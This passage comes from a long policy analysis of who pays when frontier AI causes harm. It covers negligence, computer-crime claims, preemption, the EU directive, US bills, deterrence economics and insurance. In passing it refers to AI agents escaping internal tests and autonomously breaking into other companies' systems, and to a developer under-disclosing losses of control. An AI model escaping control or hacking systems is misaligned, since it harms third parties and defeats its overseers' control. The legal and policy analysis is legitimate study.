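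A victim that can meet the terms of a computer-crime statute can recover more of its losses than it could for negligence. California's statute lets the owner of a hacked computer recover what it reasonably spent to check whether the intruder had altered or damaged anything, which would include much of the $2.5 million in the example. Hugging Face could bring that claim in its own name, which LASST cannot, but it would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which requires proof of what OpenAI's staff knew. A hacked company can also claim negligence in the same suit, which is easier to prove but would not cover most of its losses.

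### Which claims look strong, weak or untested

The ratings below assume that the plaintiffs can prove the facts they allege. No appeals court has ruled on any of these claims against a frontier developer, so even the claims rated strong rest on older cases.

| Claim | Prospects | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, for injury or property damage from an autonomous attack | Strong | The developer controlled the test |
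| A state's suit over misleading safety claims | Fairly strong | What the company said and what it knew |
| Negligence, for injury after a criminal used a hosted model | Uncertain | Whether the model made the difference |
| A computer-crime claim over an autonomous attack | Weak at first, stronger after repeated incidents | What the staff knew |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous testing | Weak and untested | Whether reasonable care could have prevented the attack |
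| Liability like an employer's for its staff | Untested | Whether courts will treat software as more than a tool |
| Product liability for a model in internal testing | Weak | The developer has not sold or distributed it |
| Negligence, for a hacked company's lost business | Weak in most states | The economic loss rule |

Sacks is right that a developer could owe a great deal of money after a cyberattack, but the amount would depend more on the kind of harm than on how bad the attack was. Patients injured by an escaped agent would have a strong claim, while thousands of companies that lost a week's sales to the same agent might recover nothing. In his September essay, Amodei feared that a botnet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and much of that would probably be lost business.

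## Statutes that widen or narrow liability, and whether approval would displace it

Judges made most of the rules that decide who pays after a cyberattack, but legislators can rewrite them. Government approval of a product does not always displace liability. American patients can usually sue the makers of approved brand-name drugs, but not the makers of the most closely reviewed medical devices, mainly because Congress wrote different statutes for the two. Sacks assumed otherwise when he described an approval process "that supersedes product liability".

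### When approval bars a lawsuit

Because tort law is mostly state law, Congress can take away a victim's claim through preemption. It can do this explicitly, in a clause that forbids states to add their own requirements. Courts can also infer preemption, and *FDA Preemption of State Tort Law in Drug Regulation* (Schuck, 2008) describes two kinds. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when state law would obstruct Congress's goals. Field preemption applies when Congress meant only federal rules to govern an entire subject.

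*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst during Charles Riegel's heart procedure. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full review of its safety and effectiveness, and a 1976 statute expressly forbids states to impose different or additional requirements on medical devices. The Supreme Court held that a jury's verdict would be such a requirement, so the statute barred the claims for negligence and strict liability. However, The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains that makers get no such protection when the FDA clears a device without a full safety review because the maker has shown that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

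A year later, the Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), allowing a claim over a drug whose label the FDA had approved. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of the anti-nausea drug reached an artery. Congress had never expressly barred suits over prescription drugs, and the Court upheld her verdict because Wyeth, the drug's maker, could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. In 2011 the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs because federal law requires them to copy the brand-name label, so they could not have changed it themselves.

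A developer that can add a safeguard to an approved model without first getting permission is in Wyeth's position, since it can satisfy both the agency and a jury, while one that needs approval for every change is closer to a generic drug maker. The more tightly an agency controls updates, the more likely a court is to find that approval displaces liability, even if the statute doesn't mention lawsuits.

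Congress can keep federal approval from displacing state claims by including a savings clause, but it has to write the clause carefully. The federal car-safety law had one, which said that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under the common law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still barred a suit over a missing airbag, because regulators had deliberately let car makers choose among several kinds of restraint. But in a 2016 case about aircraft, which Amodei uses as his model, a federal appeals court held that the FAA's approval of an engine did not remove its design from state product liability law.

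States can also protect companies under their own law, through a regulatory compliance defense. Schuck found in 2008 that only Michigan gave makers of approved drugs a complete defense, unless they had defrauded the FDA. Michigan repealed that law in 2023. Colorado and Kansas, among others, presumed that a product meeting government standards was not defective, but let the plaintiff prove otherwise. Ohio and Oregon barred only punitive damages over approved drugs. Elsewhere, a jury could treat the FDA's approval as decisive, irrelevant or anything in between.

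Schuck thinks federal approval should often displace these suits. Two juries can reach opposite verdicts on the same drug with the same label, which leaves the maker unsure what the law requires and may discourage it from developing useful medicines. But his argument applies to an agency that seeks the best balance between safety and other benefits, not one that sets only a minimum. Amodei wants federal AI law to be mainly a minimum standard, so Schuck's argument does little to support displacing liability under Amodei's plan.

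As a compromise, the law professor Catherine Sharkey would let a suit proceed when it involves a risk that the agency did not consider at approval, according to The Regulatory Review. For AI, this would allow many suits, because an agency would have little experience of what can go wrong. Developers would be most protected from suits over dangers they had disclosed, which would give them a reason to disclose.

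### What the companies have asked for

Sacks's description does not fit Anthropic's proposal, because Amodei does not want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits. To keep those lawsuits available, Congress would need a savings clause broad enough to avoid the result in *Geier*.

OpenAI's record gives Sacks a better example. In the spring of 2026, the company supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The protection would have applied to developers that published safety and transparency documents and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. But SB 3444 would not have created an approval process, since no official would have judged whether a model was safe. Illinois adopted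 a different law, SB 315, in July.

The White House has also proposed to narrow liability. According to The Fulcrum, its legislative framework of March 2026 recommends that developers not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability. An executive order of December 2025 had told Sacks and the White House science adviser to prepare those recommendations. If Congress followed the framework, much of the "massive product-liability exposure" that Sacks described in September would disappear even without an approval process.

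### The European product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles several questions that American courts still dispute. A directive sets goals that national laws must meet, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for those laws. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, will therefore probably stay under the 1985 rules until Anthropic substantially modifies it, which would make it a new product under the directive.

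Under the directive, software is a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and a company that develops an AI system is a manufacturer. The directive does not cover information, such as the contents of an e-book, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is only information. It also does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that publishes a model's weights to attract paying customers may not qualify for that exemption.

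Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable uses, including some misuse, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. This would make it hard for a developer to avoid liability by arguing that an AI agent acted independently.

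The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but gets help with the evidence. In many European countries, people who sue cannot demand as many internal documents as Americans can. Under the directive, once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while limiting the order to what is necessary and protecting trade secrets. The court also has to presume certain facts, unless the manufacturer disproves them:

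- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if the claimant would find them excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex, and shows that they are likely.

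The last presumption could help the patients in the earlier example, who were injured after a criminal used a model to attack a hospital. An American court would reject their claim because there was only a 40% chance that the model had made the difference. The directive's preamble says that the usual standard of proof can be too demanding in complex cases. National judges would decide whether a 40% chance makes the defect a "likely" cause, and they may disagree.

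When a defect and a third party's act together cause harm, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victims, so the developer could not use the American argument that the criminal's attack was a superseding cause. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. But the patients would still have to show that the model was defective. A model is not defective merely because it helped a hacker, although a safeguard that anyone could get around might make it defective.

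A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have known, so a developer could not rely on having failed to read published research on jailbreaks. Knowledge also counts if it appears while the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer controls a model as long as it can update the model, so it would have to keep looking for problems after release. National governments may remove this defense for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

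Following the law is a much weaker defense, because it succeeds only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. European regulators could therefore approve a model without protecting its developer from these claims at all, which is the opposite of what Sacks fears.

### A hacked business under the European rules

In the earlier example of a $10 million attack, the hacked company would recover nothing under the European Union's directive, because only individuals can claim for their losses. The directive also excludes property used only for work, data used for work, and purely financial loss. An American court might award the company at least the $500,000 for its ruined machines.

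If an attack destroyed a laptop that a self-employed designer used for both client work and family photographs, she could claim for the laptop and the photographs but not for her clients' files. Patients injured in an attack on a hospital would be much better protected. They could recover medical costs and lost wages, and the developer could not use a contract to limit what it owed them.

The hacked company could still sue for carelessness under national law, which the directive leaves in place. French law, for example, has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss, but the company would have to prove fault without the directive's presumptions.

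The directive also has a gap for internal tests, because a manufacturer is not liable if it neither put the product on the market nor used it commercially in the EU. An agent that escaped from a test in California and injured someone in Paris might fall outside the directive, even though it would cover the same model once the developer sold access to it in Europe.

### Europe did not choose liability instead of regulation

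Constantin, writing about Sacks's post, said that Europe had reached the same conclusion about liability in February 2025. But Europe had passed both the product liability directive and the AI Act in 2024. The two laws can reinforce each other. If a developer breaks a mandatory safety rule, an injured person may be able to use the violation to establish a presumption that the product was defective. No court has yet decided whether the AI Act's duties for frontier models count as such rules.

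In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's carelessness caused the harmful output.

The Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. Critics had argued that it overlapped with the AI Act and the new product liability rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal. The overlap was only partial, because the directive would have helped businesses as well as individuals and would have covered any kind of loss that national law recognized. Its withdrawal therefore took more protection from businesses,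 such as a company that is hacked, than from people who are physically injured, such as patients.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In the United States, the most detailed plan to widen liability comes from a nonprofit that organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, published in July 2026, is a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. After a title and a statement of its purpose, it has eight operative sections:

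- **Section 3** defines a frontier model as one that can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and could kill people or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure if nobody controlled it.
- **Section 4** makes the model a product, even if customers only use it online. A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously.
- **Section 5** makes the developer the manufacturer, unless it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that this caused the harm. A change does not count if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible.
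- **Section 6** lets a victim collect full damages from any developer, distributor or deployer that helped cause the harm. It cancels contracts that make other companies pay the developer's bill. Obeying regulations does not by itself defeat a claim.
- **Section 7** keeps each state's tests for a defect but tells courts what else to consider, including whether people could realistically stop the model and how well the developer tested it. Developers must keep records for six years, and a court may hold missing records against them.
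- **Section 8** applies the law to harm suffered in the state, models available there, and companies that regularly do business there.
- **Section 9** preserves other claims, such as negligence, and cancels terms of service that waive claims under the law.
- **Section 10** starts the law 90 days after enactment and covers any later harm, even from an older model.

The institute's best argument is that a developer controls a model's training and testing, while the victim and the startup that deployed the model may have no way to inspect either. Under the bill, victims would not have to argue, as in *Garcia*, over whether an app is a product, and the records rule would help them prove a defect. Section 5 would matter greatly for open-weight models, because developers know that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

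The bill reaches further than its sponsor suggests. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), says that the bill covers only models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and that only frontier developers, not startups, are liable. But the bill's definition of a frontier model has no computing threshold, and any company that controls such a model counts as a frontier developer, however little computing power it used. Section 6 also makes distributors and deployers liable, as the summary later acknowledges. A startup that carelessly deployed another company's model could have to pay the whole award and then try to recover the developer's share.

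Even so, the bill would leave much of a botnet's damage uncompensated, because plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and causation, and the bill does not repeal the economic loss rule. A companion bill would remove the need to prove a defect. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls proof of negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside a few companies' labs, and would therefore impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, as courts do for ultrahazardous activities. Developers could object that this would make even the most careful company pay for a disaster it could not have prevented.

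### Bills in Congress

Congress had enacted none of the proposals below by the start of December 2026. Any bill it does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Effect on liability | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Creates a federal product liability claim for AI | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Makes developers liable for hacking by recklessly designed agents | Introduced around 1 October 2026 |
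| CLAIM Act | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Adds a duty of care; overrides some state AI rules | Draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Suspends state laws aimed at model development for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' plan | Adds a duty of care; overrides state AI laws | Under discussion, September 2026 |

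The AI LEAD Act, written by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let individuals and state attorneys general sue AI developers over unsafe designs, missing warnings and broken promises. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares this to parents suing the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a company that deploys a system could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. The bill covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, so it could help a hacked company that could not claim under the European directive.

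The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits. It would also apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* supports the bill as a way to make companies responsible. The bill has two weaknesses. Applying it to past conduct cannot make anyone more careful, and its definition is so broad that it covers almost any software that uses an algorithm to help make decisions, so small firms would face the same new claims as OpenAI.

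Hawley's later bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence but easier to prove than knowledge of a break-in, which computer-crime statutes now require. OpenAI's decision to continue its test after the June alert would be the central evidence in a case like Hugging Face's. Professor Paul Ohm told the same hearing that Congress should adopt strict liability instead, while most of Hawley's fellow Republicans worried more about falling behind China.

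Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is meant to help third parties sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Four months earlier, she and Representative Jay Obernolte released the Great American AI Act, which combines audits with a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Ordinary negligence law would probably survive such a ban because it does not target AI. A state version of the Future of Life Institute's bill might be blocked, because that bill singles out frontier developers.

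Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act is meant to create a single federal rulebook, but it preserves more state law than that aim suggests. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a savings clause may leave considerable room for general state laws, and states could give people stronger protection than the bill does.

The Senate negotiators' plan comes closest to what Sacks objects to. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would combine a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. The commerce secretary could also demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). Whether the plan would displace lawsuits depends on how the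 override is worded. Victims could still sue for negligence if Congress overrode only state statutes about AI, but if it overrode every state "requirement" for AI safety, a developer could cite *Riegel* to argue that a jury's verdict counts as a requirement.

### Protection in exchange for meeting standards

Some plans would narrow liability as a reward. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls ordinary liability a "stick" and immunity a "carrot" that can persuade companies to accept audits and disclose their practices. A company that fears lawsuits can be reluctant to write down its doubts about a model, because a plaintiff may later read them to a jury. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also favors reduced liability for responsible developers, but adds that tort law comes too late to prevent every harm and needs to be paired with regulation.

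The best-known plan comes from Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the Trump White House on AI. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to join would pick one of these bodies, which would set safety and security standards and audit the developer every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over a customer's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it broke the standards or behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. If the government found that a certifying body had ignored violations, it could revoke the body's license, and every developer certified by that body would lose its protection.

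Under Ball's shield, patients injured after a criminal used a certified model in a cyberattack could not recover from a developer that had been merely careless, though their claim is already uncertain without the shield. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI, which is the claim most likely to succeed, because the shield does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models.

Ball argues that competing private certifiers could keep up with AI better than a single agency, and would be harder for industries to capture. He also thinks it makes little sense to sue the maker of a general tool over a customer's crime, since fraud victims cannot sue the phone company. That comparison is weaker for a developer that can read a hacker's requests and refuse them. Competition could reward lenient certifiers, because developers choose who audits them. The threat of losing a license would discourage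 leniency, but a certifier could earn fees for years before a disaster exposed its lax standards, and the plan would not require the certifier to pay the victims.

Developers would join Ball's plan only if the protection were worth more than the audits cost. If certification cost $20 million a year, a developer that expected misuse suits to cost it $5 million a year would stay out, but one that expected them to cost $50 million would join. A law that made misuse suits easier to win, such as the Future of Life Institute's, would therefore make the plan more attractive to developers.

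Legislators have proposed similar exchanges. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers certified by private bodies a defense against some injury claims. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over the use of AI by professionals, such as doctors, if the developers published details of how their models work and what the models cannot do.

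These plans differ most over the largest disasters. Ball suggests that the shield could weaken or end above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage, so that a certified developer could still be held liable for a catastrophe. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have left developers exposed to ordinary claims but protected them once the damage reached $1 billion.

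## How far the threat of liability would slow a developer

Sacks expects developers to be careful because they fear paying damages. A company will delay a release for that reason only if it decides, before any harm occurs, that waiting costs less than the lawsuits it risks. It can estimate the cost of those lawsuits by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the damages it would owe.

### The price of a 90-day delay

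Courts make a similar calculation when they decide whether someone was negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < PL). If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability. Hand had also decided the 1932 case about tugboats without radios, which *Catastrophic Liability* explains by comparing the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo.

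Suppose, using invented numbers, a 90-day delay would cost a developer $600 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The delay would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so under Hand's formula a careful developer would wait. If the developer had to pay for the whole loss, waiting would also save it $400 million on average.

The result changes if the developer expects to pay much less than the full loss. If courts award only 30% of losses, perhaps because most of them are purely financial, the delay saves the developer 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million. If the developer can pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, the delay saves it $200 million. In both cases it would do better to release the model at once. The delay would pay for itself only if the developer expected to pay at least $60 billion.

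Long court cases also weaken the incentive to slow down. At an interest rate of 8%, a $100 billion judgment paid in ten years costs the company about $46 billion in today's money. Slowing down then saves the company about $460 million, which is less than it costs, unless the court adds interest to the award.

### Negligence and strict liability

These figures assume strict liability, under which the developer pays for a disaster whether or not it waited. Under a negligence rule that courts applied perfectly, a developer that waited would owe nothing, so waiting would remove the whole 2% risk of a judgment rather than half of it.

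| What the developer would pay after a disaster | Saved by waiting under strict liability | Saved by waiting under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| The full $100 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 30% of the loss | $300 million | $600 million |
| $20 billion, then bankruptcy | $200 million | $400 million |

Negligence gives the developer twice the reason to wait, though a company that can pay only $20 billion would still release immediately. The advantage depends on a jury deciding that reasonable care required a 90-day delay and that failing to wait caused the disaster. Courts normally require proof that waiting would more likely than not have prevented the harm, and in this example it would have prevented only half of the disasters. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* notes, however, that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly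 careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

Economists usually credit strict liability with a different advantage, its effect on how much of a risky activity people undertake. Ramakrishnan's example is a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call the choice of route negligent if the driver drove carefully. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on those extra miles and would drive them only if the view was worth the risk. Strict liability would similarly give a developer a reason to train or release fewer dangerous models, as well as to test each one carefully.

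The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that some AI failures arise from behavior that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, and that a court cannot find that a developer neglected a precaution if none would have worked. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no developer that had argued in its defense in court that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. His answer is convincing for the release of a single dangerous model but less so for the pace of research, since a jury would seldom be asked to decide whether a company ran too many training experiments.

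Strict liability can also cause too much delay, because a developer does not receive all the benefits of its models. Suppose customers would lose another $500 million during the 90 days, perhaps because they could not use the model to find flaws in their own software. The total cost of waiting would be $1.1 billion, more than the $1 billion of harm it prevents. A developer facing strict liability would ignore the customers' loss and wait, even though a court applying Hand's formula could count that loss and excuse an immediate release.

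### When the company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might award. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined which developers would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thought commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using finances from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic had few assets they could sell, so their survival would depend on whether investors gave them more money.

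That description of Anthropic is out of date. Investors now value the company at over a trillion dollars, and its cash reserves are several times $20 billion. A $20 billion judgment would hurt Anthropic but not ruin it, so the threat of one should influence its decisions. But Anthropic could not count on its market value to cover the damages from a $100 billion disaster, because that value reflects the profits investors expect, and they would expect much less after its model had caused such a disaster. The damage from a botnet like the one Amodei fears might still exceed what Anthropic could pay.

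Ramakrishnan shows how bankruptcy distorts the choice between precautions. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can choose between a release with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company took reasonable care if it chose the safer release, so its lawyers could argue internally that precautions offer some protection against bankruptcy.

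Another of Ramakrishnan's examples suggests that this protection may not be enough. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion disaster. A $10 million safety program would leave a 1% risk of the disaster, and a $200 million program would leave a 0.1% risk. The better program would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm. But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so its expected loss under the cheaper program is only $50 million. It would not spend an extra $190 million to avoid that loss, even if the better program guaranteed that no jury would blame the developer.

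A large lawsuit can even make a company more reckless while the case is pending. A company that expects a judgment to bankrupt it has little more to lose, so it might rush out a powerful new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection".

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

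Differences in knowledge mostly favor liability, because developers know their own models better than an agency does. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a court can decide what care was reasonable in each case, whereas a regulator has to keep its rules up to date with the technology. But a developer's advantage is smaller for dangers that nobody understands well, such as loss of control. A regulator that received incident reports from every developer might also notice a pattern that no single company could see.

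A company's ability to pay is a reason to prefer liability for ordinary accidents at the largest companies, and regulation for catastrophes and for small companies that can do more damage than they could pay for.

**The chance of escaping a lawsuit** is a strong reason to favor regulation, because many serious harms would not lead to a successful claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention election interference, which may harm a whole society without causing the physical injury or property damage that courts usually compensate. If a model helps thieves take $50 from each of a million people, few victims will find it worthwhile to sue unless lawyers can combine their claims. And nobody could sue after human extinction, so the risk of it adds nothing to a developer's expected damages. Trout's partial reply is that smaller catastrophes and extinction may have related causes. If so, a developer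 that guards against smaller catastrophes to avoid liability will also reduce the risk of extinction.

Weil, who wants liability to be the centerpiece of AI governance, admits in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability leaves another gap. Safety research is a public good, because other companies can use the results without paying for them. Suppose a developer spent $600 million learning how to keep AI agents under control, and the results halved the risk from every company's agents. The threat of lawsuits would reward the developer only for reducing its own risk, so it would probably do too little of this research.

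Harm from models that a company uses only internally is also hard to deter. Product liability generally does not apply to these models, though negligence law does if one escapes or someone steals it. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A developer with poorly protected model weights could face a similar claim. But a company that uses one model to build a more dangerous successor may injure nobody at that stage. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it little reason to adopt the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for internal use, unless it expects to pay for harm the successor causes later.

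**Administrative costs** are usually lower under liability than under regulation, because courts act only after someone claims to have been harmed, while regulators must also examine safe products. This advantage is small when there are so few frontier developers. If an agency reviewed 30 models a year at $20 million each, it would spend $600 million. One 90-day delay costs the same amount in the example, so the delays the agency imposed could cost far more than its staff.

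### What developers choose to find out

Ramakrishnan argues that liability, which is supposed to make companies use what they know about their models, can also discourage them from learning more. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, future plaintiffs may be able to use the results to help prove that the model caused an injury. The results may also show that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages, an extra award meant to punish the defendant. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive not to test. Ramakrishnan finds this incentive especially troubling for AI because society depends on developers to discover most of the risks.

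A company that worries only about lawsuits might prefer to publish a model's weights, even if that is more dangerous, because victims have more trouble tracing an attack to a downloaded model than to one on the developer's own servers. A negligence rule partly corrects this incentive, since a jury could decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

One reply is that careful testing also protects a company in court. In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI said it had thoroughly tested GPT-4o, the model their son used, including for effects on mental health, and that the model had passed. A developer that had avoided such tests could not have said this. Still, a company may learn to run only tests it expects its model to pass.

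Lawsuits can also bring out information that a company would have kept private. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. Ramakrishnan cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds's finding that investigations by plaintiffs' lawyers helped start recalls of dangerous cars. But these investigations usually begin after someone has been hurt, which is too late for the worst risks.

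Switching to strict liability would not solve the problem. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove that the company was careless, but evidence of carelessness would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Proof that a model caused harm would also become more damaging, because the company could no longer defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

Legislatures could instead give developers a financial reason to learn about their risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that harm someone after failing to investigate or disclose the danger, or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors might have to pay with their own money. He doubts that any of this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and let independent experts check that they do.

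OpenAI publicly disclosed far fewer losses of control than it reported to California's attorney general, as Ramakrishnan's argument would predict, although the company may have had other reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, published an account of its own models' break-ins. State laws that require incident reports should make it harder for companies to keep quiet about incidents, but they do less to make companies look for dangers.

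### Punitive damages for near misses

In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster might be. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases, while the company can still pay.

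Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 10% chance of first causing a much smaller accident that reveals the same flaw. A court could add $10 billion in punitive damages to the award for the smaller accident. Before release, the developer would then face an expected cost of $1 billion from those damages (10% of $10 billion), the same as if it had to pay for the larger disaster.

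This would correct the incentive without waiting for the catastrophe, but judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, with experts disagreeing by factors of a hundred or more. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 100 times the compensation. A legislature could remove the need to prove recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

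The plan also depends on a smaller accident happening first. If a model's first serious failure is a catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award the damages. Because a near miss could cost $10 billion, developers would have an even stronger reason to conceal one, so the plan would work best alongside mandatory incident reports.

### What insurers could do, and what they now exclude

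An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has reasons to do some of a regulator's work. According to Trout, it can inspect a customer's safety practices, charge riskier customers more, leave customers to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that in 1896 fire insurers founded the association behind many American fire codes. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company may take more risks when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's supervision outweighs this effect.

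Many insurers are now avoiding AI instead of supervising it. CSIS reports that more than 60 of them sought permission in 2026 to exclude AI from business policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on 1 January. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business might lose its cover on a plaintiff's allegation alone. However, AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so, and many companies can still insure against physical injuries and property damage from AI defects.

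Businesses that use AI may also have trouble recovering their losses from the developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit most claims by a business customer to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. This reduces the damages OpenAI can expect to owe the companies most likely to notice a fault.

Developers can buy little insurance compared with what they might owe. OpenAI reportedly has cover for up to $300 million, which is 0.3% of the loss in the delay example. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Each company has reportedly considered setting up its own insurance company, called a captive, but this would leave most of the risk with the developer. Start-ups are competing to help insurers price AI risk, according to an employee of one such start-up who wrote for the Institute for Law & AI. But CSIS says specialist policies cover at most $25 million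 to $50 million per customer.

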